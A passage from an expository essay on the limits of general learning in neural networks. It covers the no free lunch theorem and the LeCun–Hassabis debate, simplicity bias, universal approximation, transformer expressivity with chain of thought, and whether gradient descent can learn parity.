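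A learner can beat chance only if it prefers some functions to others that fit the training data equally well. This preference, called its inductive bias, helps only if it suits the problem. Marcus's copying networks had a bias toward 0 for the last digit, which suited even numbers but not odd ones.

It does not follow that every useful learner is narrow, because the average gives equal weight to every possible function, and almost all of them have no pattern. For instance, with 100 unseen cases, any learner gets at least 70 right on only about one in 25,000 of the possible labellings.

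In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun argues that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, because few of all possible functions have a pattern. That number is tiny as a share of all possible tasks, but the share could still include every task that anyone will ever want done.

The theorem also applies to Solomonoff induction. The shortest program for a patternless sequence is about as long as the sequence, so the guarantee allows a mistake on nearly every symbol. The method beats chance only on sequences with short programs.

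### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but humans are specialised. They play chess badly compared with machines, for example, because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play. He also said that humans seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems beyond them (quoted in Fast Company, 2025).

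Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. A general system, in his sense, has an architecture that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and foundation models (the large networks behind products such as chatbots) as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. On chess, Hassabis was more impressed that people had invented it, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

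LeCun replied in writing in February 2026, in the paper with Goldfeder and colleagues. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence in Hassabis's sense to mean adapting to any computable task with enough time and resources. They say humans can do neither, because even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a "tiny sliver" of possible problems. They add that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him.

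The Turing-machine argument doesn't establish that a system is general, because a system that can run any program may still be unable to find the right one. An empty expert-system shell can also express any computation, so it would count as general by this standard even though it learns nothing. Hassabis does specify that the system can learn, but with unlimited time a computer could learn by trying every program in order of length until one fitted the data. Brains and networks should therefore be judged by what they can learn with the time and data they have.

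Hassabis's point about chess and aircraft is better evidence because it concerns what people have learned under real limits. Evolution cannot have selected people for their ability to design jet engines. LeCun could reply that people choose problems that suit their minds, and that building civilisation took many people and thousands of years. Still, the range of those problems is hard to explain if the brain is only a collection of skills for survival.

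LeCun's chess example compares performance at one task, which is weak evidence of the ability to learn others. The cheap gadget that beats him at chess cannot learn to cook. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation as something animals do and humans cannot do at a high level. But blind people who navigate by echoes show how adaptable humans are, even if bats are better at it. If "specialised" describes every system that cannot solve all possible problems, it applies to both R1 and the engineers who taught McDermott, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

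Part of the dispute is therefore about the word "general". LeCun told Manyika that he objects to the word but has no doubt machines will one day match humans in all domains. His later statements emphasise learning. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that, at a summit in India in February 2026, he called humans "extremely specialised" but adaptability the hallmark of intelligence. Later that year he wrote that intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without prior training, and that current language models do not have it.

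The two sides disagree less about current models than their language suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis gave AGI a 50 per cent chance within the decade, but not through models built exactly like today's. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said around the time of the company's 2026 I/O conference that their reasoning keeps getting more general but that they still cannot learn from experience (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*).

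### One bias for many domains

Even if every learner needs a bias, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that a preference for simplicity can serve many domains, because real data are highly structured. If each domain needed its own bias, an engineer would have to choose a learner for each problem, much as a knowledge engineer chose rules. Goldblum and colleagues start from the same fact as LeCun, that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more. LeCun infers that intelligence has to specialise, while Goldblum and colleagues infer that the no free lunch theorem averages over data quite unlike the data people collect.

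The researchers tested this by using trained networks to compress labels. A million yes-or-no labels normally take a million bits. If a network gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, each label takes only −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. Even if storing the network takes 100,000 bits, the total is only about 250,000. Random labels would almost never compress this much. The networks greatly compressed the labels of two collections of photographs and of most of the data tables the researchers tried.

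Another experiment trained small convolutional networks on data they were not designed for. The researchers turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks into an image with one pixel per column. Convolution's assumptions about neighbouring pixels and position don't apply to these tables, but the networks still predicted well on new rows.

To explain why, Goldblum and colleagues use a bound on the error a trained network will make on new cases:

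error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*)

Here *K* is the length in bits of the shortest description of the trained network, *n* is the number of training cases, and *δ* is the largest chance that the bound fails. Suppose there are a million training cases and *δ* is 0.01. If the network compresses to 10,000 bits, its error on new cases will be at most about 6 percentage points higher than on the training cases. If it compresses only to a million bits, the margin is 59 points, which is useless for a yes-or-no question. For the networks trained on tables, the bound was close to their actual error.

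This formula does not include the size of the function class, so a designer can widen the class without weakening the guarantee, as long as training still finds a function with a short description. Wilson cites a calculation for a network with millions of parameters that sorts photographs into ten categories. With at least 95 per cent probability, the network's error rate is at most 16.6 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for guessing. The bound applies only to new cases from the same distribution as the training cases.

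Goldblum and colleagues also tested language models for this preference for simplicity. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + *i*) × *i*, and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave to each. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas became more complex, and larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from human writing, so the researchers ran a simpler test on untrained versions of GPT-2, an earlier model. They set its parameters randomly and had it generate strings of ten binary symbols. Repetitive strings such as 0000000000 and 0101010101 were exponentially more common than complex ones. Some of the bias therefore comes from the network's design, although a bias towards repetition is much weaker than a preference for the right physical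 law.

Wilson uses polynomials to show how a learner can be both flexible and biased. A polynomial with terms up to *x*² can fit only simple curves, while one with terms up to *x*¹⁵ can fit complicated curves but tends to fit the noise in small datasets. He added a penalty that grows with the power of *x*, so that the larger polynomial uses its higher terms only when they are needed to fit the data. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others on three problems of different complexity, with every amount of training data he tried.

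Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard restriction on which functions a model can represent. Convolution is a hard restriction, but Wilson reports that vision transformers, which lack it, can learn to treat shifted images more consistently than convolutional networks do. In this case the network can learn from data an assumption that an expert would otherwise have to supply.

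Goldfeder and colleagues argue from the theorem that, with finite energy, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will outperform one that spreads its effort over infinitely many. For example, they do not expect a system that also folds laundry to match AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. They may be right about the best performance on a single task. But their argument relies on the assumption that effort on one task does not help with the others, and they acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. The experiments with tables and photographs suggest that even very different tasks share some structure.

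A preference for simplicity helps a network find the right rule only if it is the right kind of simplicity. In most programming languages, "copy the input" is a shorter program than "copy the input but make the last digit 0". Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to shorter programs, would therefore favour the correct rule in Marcus's experiment, but his networks learned the other one. A rule's simplicity for a network depends on the network's parameters and how training changes them, and it need not match the length of a program. Goldblum and colleagues recognise a similar problem in transformers, the networks behind most language models. A standard transformer does limited computation for each input, so it cannot implement many short algorithms that would generalise well.

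## Can the function class be made as general as wanted?

The algorithms a network can implement depend on its architecture, which designers can change. The oldest example is the single unit that could not compare two voltages. Its task is the smallest case of the parity function, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

### Parity and the hidden layer

Algebra shows why no weights work for two bits. Suppose the unit outputs 1 when *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y* + *b* is above zero. Inputs 0 and 0 should give 0, so *b* cannot be positive. A single 1 should give 1, so *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* must both be positive, and so must their sum, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*. But two 1s should give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* cannot be positive. Since *b* is not positive either, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* cannot be positive, which is a contradiction.

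Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, explain that networks without a layer between input and output tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. In this problem, however, the least similar inputs, 00 and 11, need the same output. Their solution adds one hidden unit between the inputs and the output. Each input adds 1 to the hidden unit, which has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit adds the two inputs, subtracts 2 if the hidden unit is on, and turns on if the total exceeds 0.5. The total is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 for both 00 and 11.

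Longer strings need more hidden units, and Rumelhart and colleagues describe a network that uses *N* of them for *N* bits. One comes on if at least one input is 1, the next if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds their outputs with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. If three inputs are 1, three hidden units come on and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If four inputs are 1, the total is 0. The network therefore needs only ten hidden units to compute the parity of ten bits, whereas a table of all possible inputs would have 1,024 rows.

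Each of these hidden units is connected to all the inputs. Minsky and Papert proved in *Perceptrons* that at least one has to be, if the network computes parity with one hidden layer and an output unit that only compares a weighted sum of that layer with a threshold. The essay *reading perceptron book* goes through the proof. Suppose no hidden unit is connected to more than *k* of the *N* inputs. Reordering the inputs does not change their parity, so averaging the weights over all reorderings gives a machine that still computes parity. The sum at its output unit is a polynomial in *t*, the number of 1s, with degree at most *k*. As *t* rises from 0 to *N*, the correct answer switches *N* times, so the sum has to cross the threshold *N* times. This requires a polynomial of degree at least *N*, so *k* must be at least *N*.

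The theorem rules out machines whose hidden units each see only a small part of the input, and it doesn't apply to the counting network. In *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert), Papert himself limits the book's negative results to one-layer perceptrons.

### Any continuous function, at a price

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, published proofs that networks with one hidden layer are universal approximators. For any continuous function *f* on a bounded region and any permitted error *ε*, some such network stays within *ε* of *f*(*x*) throughout the region.

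*A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, from *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, shows how to build such a network for one input between 0 and 1. A unit's output rises smoothly, but a very large input weight makes the rise almost a step. A weight of 1,000 and a bias of −200 put the step at 0.2, and another unit can have its step at 0.4. If the output adds 0.7 times the first unit and subtracts 0.7 times the second, the pair contributes 0.7 between 0.2 and 0.4 and almost nothing elsewhere. Five such pairs can cover the interval with flat pieces, each of any height. If the slope of *f* is never steeper than 1, the pieces can stay within about 0.1 of it, and more pairs reduce the error further.

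The trouble comes with more inputs. Five pieces per input make 25 cells for two inputs and nearly ten million for ten. Smooth functions need fewer cells because they change more predictably between points. If *d* is the number of inputs and *r* is the number of derivatives that stay within a fixed bound, the number of parameters grows like

(1/*ε*)^(*d*/*r*).

With an error of 0.1, ten inputs and *r* = 2, this is on the order of 100,000. With a hundred inputs it is 10⁵⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Even an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs.

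The formula comes from counting distinct smooth functions. Suppose the region is divided into cells of width *h*, each containing a small bump that points either up or down. If *r* derivatives have to stay bounded, a bump can be only about *h*^*r* high. Bumps of height *ε* therefore need cells about *ε*^(1/*r*) wide, and (1/*ε*)^(*d*/*r*) cells of that width fit in the region. Each pattern of up and down bumps is a different smooth function, so an approximation with an error smaller than *ε* must get the direction of every bump right, which requires storing one bit per cell.

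This argument sets a minimum number of bits, but the minimum number of parameters depends on a further condition. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) proves that a network needs about (1/*ε*)^(*d*/*r*) weights if the weights change continuously as the target function changes. No other method needs fewer parameters under this condition, so *The Representation Power of Neural Networks* (2020) calls networks optimal for smooth functions, even though the number of weights they need grows exponentially with *d* too.

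If the weights may jump when the target changes slightly, fewer are enough. *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) gives a construction that beats the bound in this way. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, discuss deep networks that halve the exponent, which would reduce 10⁵⁰ to 10²⁵. They also give a formula with only three parameters that can approximate any continuous function of one input between 0 and 1:

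*θ*₁ cos(*θ*₂ cos(⌊*θ*₃*x*⌋)).

The brackets around *θ*₃*x* mean rounding down. If *θ*₃ is 1,000, rounding divides the interval into a thousand numbered cells. For any list of a thousand numbers between −1 and 1, some value of *θ*₂ makes the outer cosine match the list as closely as wanted, and *θ*₁ scales the result. But *θ*₂ needs an enormous number of digits, because they have to store the whole list. Mao and Xu therefore count the bits a method needs, and by that measure the formula applies to every method.

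Networks can do far better on a smaller set of target functions. For example, some functions are averages of very many single units, with a limit on the total weight. A network can approximate such a function by sampling a few of the units, much as a pollster samples voters. With *N* units the error is on the order of 1/√*N*, so about a hundred units give an error of 0.1 whatever the number of inputs. Mao and Xu attribute rates like this to the restricted set of targets rather than to any superiority of neural networks.

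A designer can widen the class to include every continuous function, but most of those functions will still be impractical to approximate. This limit matters only if useful tasks resemble an arbitrary pattern of bumps.

### Functions with efficient programs

Many useful tasks have efficient programs, and a network can simulate a program without storing a table of its answers. Suppose a Turing machine takes *T* steps to answer a yes-or-no question about a string of bits. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and finitely many internal states. If we write out the tape after each step as a new row, the record has about *T* rows of *T* cells, because the head can reach at most about *T* cells in *T* steps.

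The content of each cell depends only on the cell directly above it, that cell's two neighbours, and the machine's state if the head is on one of those three. A small group of units can compute this content, because a single unit can act as an AND, OR or NOT gate (the hidden unit with a threshold of 1.5 was an AND gate), and combinations of these gates can compute any function of a few bits. One copy of the group for every cell gives a network of size about *T*². A program that takes 1,000 steps becomes about a million small groups, whereas a table for 1,000 input bits would have more than 10³⁰⁰ rows.

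All these groups are identical, so a designer could tie their weights together, as Dalrymple proposed in his essay for Edge. Even though the network is large, it has a short description. Chollet argued that most programs do not have the form of a continuous transformation, but with this construction a network can reproduce any of them on bit strings of a given length.

### Depth, recurrence and memory

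A program for parity works on strings of any length, but the network built from it works only for a given length because it has a fixed number of inputs and layers. The number of layers, called the network's depth, limits how many operations it can perform in sequence, with each using the result of the one before.

Minsky and Papert's example of a task that needs many such operations is deciding whether a figure on a grid is connected. To do this, a perceptron needs units that look at more and more of the grid as the grid grows. But a small robot that moves around the grid can solve the problem while remembering only two locations at a time, as *reading perceptron book* recounts. Minsky and Papert concluded that connectedness is inherently serial.

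A recurrent network can take many steps because it feeds its own state back in as input. For parity, it only has to store whether the count so far is odd or even. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine. Their network stores a list of unlimited length in the digits of a single number. In decimal, the list 3, 1, 4 could be stored as 0.314. To put a 2 at the front, the network adds 2 and divides by 10, which gives 0.2314. The proof therefore needs numbers of unlimited precision. A real network has a fixed number of bits per number, so it would lose the end of a long list.

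Another solution is to keep the memory outside the network. In 2014 Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka of DeepMind introduced the Neural Turing Machine, in which a network learns to read from and write to a separate table of numbers. A larger table provides more memory without adding parameters. The design is now mostly of historical interest, but its designers had to solve a problem that affects every attempt to train a network to behave like a program.

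### How discrete operations become differentiable

An ordinary computer reads one memory cell at a time, and the choice of cell has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The Neural Turing Machine instead reads a weighted average of all the cells. If the weights are 0.9 on a cell containing 5 and 0.1 on a cell containing 3, it reads 4.8. The weights can change smoothly, so training can gradually shift them towards the right cell.

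Similar substitutions work for other operations. Edge's essay mentions differentiable versions of stacks and queues, two common ways of storing a list, and Flux notes that researchers have built a differentiable interpreter for a programming language. A choice between two branches of a program can become a mixture of their results, with weights *p* and 1 − *p*. Modern software can also differentiate a program with an ordinary if-statement by following whichever branch the program took, but this gives no information about how to change the condition.

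Mixtures have several drawbacks. The program has to compute both branches, and to read from a memory of a million cells it has to read all of them. Intermediate values may also make no sense. If R1 added a missing tape drive with weight 0.5, the order would contain half a drive. Errors build up over long computations. If every read puts 99 per cent of its weight on the right cell, and each depends on the one before, the right content makes up only about 37 per cent of the result after a hundred reads.

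Sharper choices reduce the blur but weaken the training signal. Rumelhart and colleagues replaced the perceptron's hard threshold with the smooth squeezing function from the tape-drive unit. Its slope is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its output. The slope is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but about 0.001 when *p* is 0.999, so training hardly changes the weights of a unit whose output is close to 0 or 1. An output of exactly 0 or 1 would need infinite weights, so they used 0.1 and 0.9 as training targets instead.

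Designers often make the function class smaller. When fitting a differential equation to data, for instance, the scientist supplies the equation's form and training finds only a few constants. Flux describes such models as far more constrained than neural networks in what they can represent, which makes a good result easier to get.

### Transformers and written steps

Transformers also use weighted averages to look things up. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. For each token, a process called attention scores the other tokens available to it for relevance and averages their contents, giving more weight to higher scores. A longer input adds tokens but doesn't add layers.

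*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what this design can compute, comparing it with circuits of logic gates. In two relevant classes of circuit, AC⁰ and TC⁰, the depth stays the same however long the input is, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. AC⁰ circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs. TC⁰ circuits can also use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity, but TC⁰ circuits can, by counting the 1s as the network with *N* hidden units did.

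The functions a transformer can compute when it answers immediately depend on its precision, the number of bits in each number it computes with. If the precision stays fixed as inputs grow, the transformer can compute only what AC⁰ circuits can, so it must fail at parity on long enough strings. If the precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, it can compute only what TC⁰ circuits can. The logarithm is about 10 bits for 1,000 tokens and 20 for a million, enough to number every position. The proofs translate each part of a layer into a small circuit and join the circuits. The whole circuit has a fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed.

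Theorists believe that TC⁰ leaves out many problems that ordinary programs solve quickly. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) list tasks that a standard transformer cannot do for inputs of every length. These include tracking state, such as the order of five cups after a long series of swaps, and deciding whether two points in a network of one-way links are connected. The results rely on unproven assumptions, and Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody knows whether TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a program can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the input length.

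The limit changes if the model can write intermediate steps before its answer and then read them, a practice called chain of thought. In the cups example, the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so a fixed number of layers is enough. The following table shows what a transformer can compute on an input of *n* tokens, assuming that its precision grows logarithmically with *n*.

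| Written steps | Steps if *n* is 1,000 | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | About 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to *n* | Thousands | Any task that needs only a fixed number of remembered states, such as the cups, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² time |
| A fixed power of *n* | A million for *n*² | Exactly the problems in P |
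| Unlimited | No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

A few written steps therefore add little. Merrill and Sabharwal also doubt that running a large transformer would be practical if the number of steps were a high power of *n*.

The proofs construct a transformer that simulates a Turing machine. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. The transformer doesn't store the tape, so to find the symbol under the head, it adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

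The addition is awkward because attention computes averages, not sums. A tape head 3 cells to the right of its start has an average move of 0.3 after 10 steps and 0.15 after 20, so the same position has different values at different times. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by pairing each average with 1 divided by the number of steps. The resulting pairs, (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05), point in the same direction, so rescaling them to the same length makes them identical, and attention can match them.

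This construction uses a slightly modified form of the rescaling step in real transformers. It also uses hard attention, which ignores every position except those with the highest score. Real transformers use softmax attention, in which each position's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. With a million positions, the best match needs a score almost 14 points above the others to get half the total weight. In earlier constructions, the gap between the best and second-best scores shrinks as the context grows. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) argues that converting them to softmax would therefore require unrealistically large weights.

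Brösamle and Eckstein designed a different simulation in which the scores stay well separated. It works with softmax and with numbers rounded to a common 16-bit format, for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. But the model's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so no single model simulates computations of every length. They know of one proof that a softmax transformer of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine, but that transformer needs exponentially more steps than the machine, and its precision must grow in proportion to the machine's running time.

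Their paper also considers models that periodically replace their written steps with a summary, so the context has to hold only what the computation currently needs rather than its whole history. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure for Sudoku. With summaries, the models reliably solved very hard puzzles. Without them, models of the same size failed once the written steps became too long. Larger models did better on long contexts, while going from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This fits their theory better than the earlier proofs, which suggest higher precision as the remedy, though the evidence comes from only one task. They also warn that a transformer may be hard to train on a procedure even if it can represent it.

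A transformer can also add steps without writing them. A looped transformer passes its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly, which is a form of recurrence. According to research summarised in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), looping can do any deterministic computation that chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. Written steps can also reproduce the circuits discussed earlier. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) reports that a transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* tokens can simulate a circuit of size *T*.

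These results support the earlier objection to Darwiche's contrast between a function and a map, which was that a language model can write more steps for a harder route. The model's context window is finite, but every real computer also has finite memory.

### Other universal classes

Universality alone does not make a technology general, since many older methods have it too. In 1885 Karl Weierstrass proved that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval, and the result extends to many inputs. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap, 2025) treats polynomials and neural networks alike, as families of functions that come closer to any target as they grow. In that framework, universal approximation means only that the error eventually approaches zero. How quickly it falls and how to construct a good approximation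 are separate questions. For smooth functions, polynomials also need (1/*ε*)^(*d*/*r*) parameters.

Kernel methods can also approximate any continuous function, given a suitable measure of similarity between inputs. They store a set of points and base each output on a weighted sum of the input's similarity to those points. They learn the weights from examples, and for the common versions training is certain to find the best fit to the data, so deep learning is not the only method that is both universal and able to learn from examples.

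Expert systems also had a universal function class, because a Turing machine's instructions are if-then rules, such as "in state A, if the symbol is 1, write 0, move right and go to state B". An engine like R1's could apply such rules if its working memory were unlimited. Four rules are enough to compute the parity of a string of any length. One is "if the count so far is odd and the next bit is 1, make it even", and the others cover the remaining combinations of parity and bit. A transformer with fixed precision and no written intermediate steps cannot compute parity on long strings.

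The visual proof of universal approximation builds a network that works like a set of rules. Neural Networks and Deep Learning compares each step to an if-then-else statement and the finished network to a lookup table. For example, a pair of units can implement the rule "if the input is between 0.2 and 0.4, output 0.7", and an engineer could approximate any continuous function by writing enough of these rules. Rules can also multiply and add, so an expert system could run a trained neural network, though very slowly.

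The reply is therefore right that a designer can widen a network's function class until it contains the function a task requires, if the network has enough parameters, precision and steps. The same is true of expert systems. Given a fast enough computer, one of the rule bases McDermott could have written would play chess better than any person, but he had no way to find it.

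## Can gradient descent find the general functions in the class?

McDermott's difficulty also arises with neural networks. The function class may contain exactly the function a task requires, but training still has to find the parameters that produce it, using limited examples and computation.

In the worst case, even fitting the training data is infeasible. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that finding the best weights for a network with only two hidden units is NP-hard. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would also solve many well-known scheduling and route-planning problems, and researchers have looked for one for decades without success. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) notes that the problem stays NP-hard even if some setting of the weights fits every example perfectly.

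Prediction can be infeasible too. Suppose a cipher scrambles messages with a secret 128-bit key, and the task is to predict the first bit of the scrambled message. The function has a short program, and 200 examples almost certainly rule out every wrong key, because a wrong key matches each example only about half the time. But with a good cipher, nobody knows how to find the right key much faster than by trying up to 2¹²⁸ keys. If secure ciphers exist, no efficient method can learn every function that has an efficient program. The bias towards simplicity that Goldblum and colleagues measured cannot overcome this, because a function can have a short program and still be infeasible to find.

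A more realistic standard is the universal learner, which can efficiently learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples. No efficient algorithm can learn the cipher, so a universal learner doesn't have to learn it.

These worst cases are a poor guide to everyday training. Many modern networks have more parameters than training examples, and gradient descent usually fits the data easily. Many different parameter settings then fit equally well, and Abbe and colleagues note that most of them would generalise horribly. Whether a network generalises therefore depends on which settings training reaches.

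### A network with a learner built in

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can be a universal learner. In their setting, the learner must learn a function drawn at random from a known collection, given random inputs with the correct outputs. If some algorithm can learn such functions in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of input bits), then SGD can train some network of polynomial size to almost the same accuracy in a polynomial number of steps. The designer must choose the network's starting weights without knowing which function will be drawn.

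The construction is easiest to follow for parity. For each set of input bits, the collection contains a function that outputs 1 when an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to discover the set. An ordinary program can do this by solving linear equations. Given that 110 has the label 1 and 011 has the label 0, it can work out the label of 101. Adding the first two strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives the third, and adding their labels the same way gives 1. With 30 examples that it cannot derive from one another, the program can label any 30-bit input.

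Abbe and Sandon build a network that runs such a program while SGD trains it. Some weights serve as memory, each storing a bit in its sign. Logic gates elsewhere in the network read the memory and the current example and calculate what to store next. The gates' units use a function that is flat for inputs above 1.5 or below −1.5, and their inputs always fall in those ranges. The slope there is zero, so training never alters the gates. Control units can shut the path through any memory weight, which makes the slope for that weight zero as well. If the path is open and the network's output is wrong, the training step is exactly the size needed to multiply the weight by −1, which flips the stored bit.

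When the network's output is correct, the error is zero and no weight changes, so the network cannot store the example. While it is still collecting examples, it therefore guesses the label at random, prepares to store the example with that guess, and outputs the opposite. If the guess is right, the output is wrong and the error triggers the storage; otherwise nothing is stored. Only about half the examples get stored, so a network for 30 bits needs about 60 examples, and 930 bits of memory to hold the 30 it keeps.

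In this network, SGD only writes to memory. The designer built the whole method for solving equations into the starting weights, and training doesn't change it. The network is more like R1, where McDermott wrote the rules and only the working memory changed during a run, than like a network that starts from random weights. So although the theorem proves that universal learning by SGD is possible, it doesn't explain why ordinary training works.

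Abbe and Sandon also show that the starting weights can encode a more general algorithm, which learns anything learnable within a chosen polynomial limit on time and examples. Any proof that deep learning can't learn something another efficient algorithm can learn must therefore add a restriction, such as random starting weights.

Welper (2020), in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, reached a similar result by another route. He starts with any network and any algorithm that can compute good weights for it, then adds layers so that gradient descent ends with the weights the algorithm would compute. Each training step carries out one step of the algorithm. In one version, the error never rises during training, but the added layers must be large enough to encode every possible state of the algorithm's memory. A far smaller version works if the error may sometimes rise.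 Welper says he does not intend the construction for practical use.

### When the gradient has almost no signal

SGD can learn parity in this way because it uses one example at a time. Abbe and Sandon proved that the result changes if each step uses the average gradient over all possible inputs and a little random noise affects the weights. Their explanation relies on a quantity called cross-predictability, which measures how much the functions in a collection resemble one another. If outputs are coded as +1 and −1, it is

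CP = E_(*F*, *F*′) ( E_*X* [ *F*(*X*) *F*′(*X*) ] )².

Here *F* and *F*′ are two functions drawn independently from the collection, *X* is a random input, and E means the average. The inner average is 1 if the two functions always agree, 0 if they agree on half the inputs, and −1 if they never agree. Squaring it and averaging over all pairs of functions gives the cross-predictability.

With bits coded as +1 and −1, a parity function is the product of a chosen set of bits. Two parity functions with different sets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the inner average is 0 unless both draws give the same set. The cross-predictability is therefore the chance of drawing the same set twice. There are 4,060 ways to choose 3 bits from 30, so this chance is 1 in 4,060 for products of 3 bits, and it is about 1 in 155 million for products of 15.

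The number of possible targets limits how much the gradient can depend on the target. The target affects the slope for each weight only through an average, over inputs, of the label times a quantity the network computes. Different parity functions are uncorrelated, so the squares of their correlations with that quantity add up to at most 1. With 155 million possible targets, the typical correlation is at most about 1/12,500, compared with 1/64 for products of 3 bits. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever 15 bits are in the set, and a small amount of noise hides the difference.

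The theorem puts a ceiling on accuracy after training:

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (*J*/*σ*) × (1/*m* + CP)^(1/4).

*J* is the total length of the gradient steps the network would take if its labels were coin flips, *σ* is the amount of noise in each step, and *m* is the number of examples in each step. For 30 bits, the ceiling is too high to be useful, because the fourth root of 1 in 155 million is about 0.009 and *J*/*σ* can easily be in the hundreds. The theorem becomes useful for longer inputs. If the sets contain half of the bits, the cross-predictability shrinks exponentially as inputs get longer, while *J*/*σ* grows only polynomially in any training run of reasonable size, so accuracy approaches 50 per cent. If the size of the sets stays fixed, a suitable network can still learn them.

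A sharper version of the result covers parity functions with sets of any size. With *n* bits, for large enough *n*, noisy gradient descent fails if it takes fewer than 2^(*n*/10) steps, even if the variance of the noise is only 2^(−*n*/10). For 1,000 bits, that means about 10³⁰ steps and a variance of about 10⁻³⁰. A program that solves equations could still find the function with this little noise in the labels, so the difficulty comes from gradient descent and not from the problem.

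The ceiling does not apply to SGD because, with the term 1/*m*, the formula allows any accuracy when *m* is 1. Each example gives an equation that the set must satisfy, and averaging over many examples cancels these equations out. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already proved in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) that the gradient is almost independent of the target parity function. Abbe and Sandon explain that this was strong evidence that training would fail, but not a proof, because the right procedure can recover the set from gradients on individual examples.

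Abbe and colleagues later showed that the contrast between single examples and full averages depends on rounding. If a computer rounds each slope to about the nearest thousandth, a suitable network trained on batches of fewer than about 125 examples is still a universal learner. The network loses that power when the batch size exceeds roughly a million times the logarithm of the input length. Even full-batch training on a million examples is universal if the computer keeps about 23 bits of precision for each slope. The precision matters because the average contains information about each example only in its last digits. Deep-learning systems often use fewer bits than this, so the limit is relevant in practice.

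Gradient descent can learn most useful tasks much more easily than parity. Abbe and Sandon expect labels for images and sounds to correlate with simple features that a random network already computes to some extent. For example, the objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. Training can improve such a feature a little and then build on it. This doesn't work for parity, because a network that has found 14 of the 15 bits does no better than one that has found none. Abbe and Sandon believe that deciding whether certain large random graphs are connected is similarly hard, because no small part of the graph indicates whether the whole is connected, but they have not proved it.

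### Training from random weights

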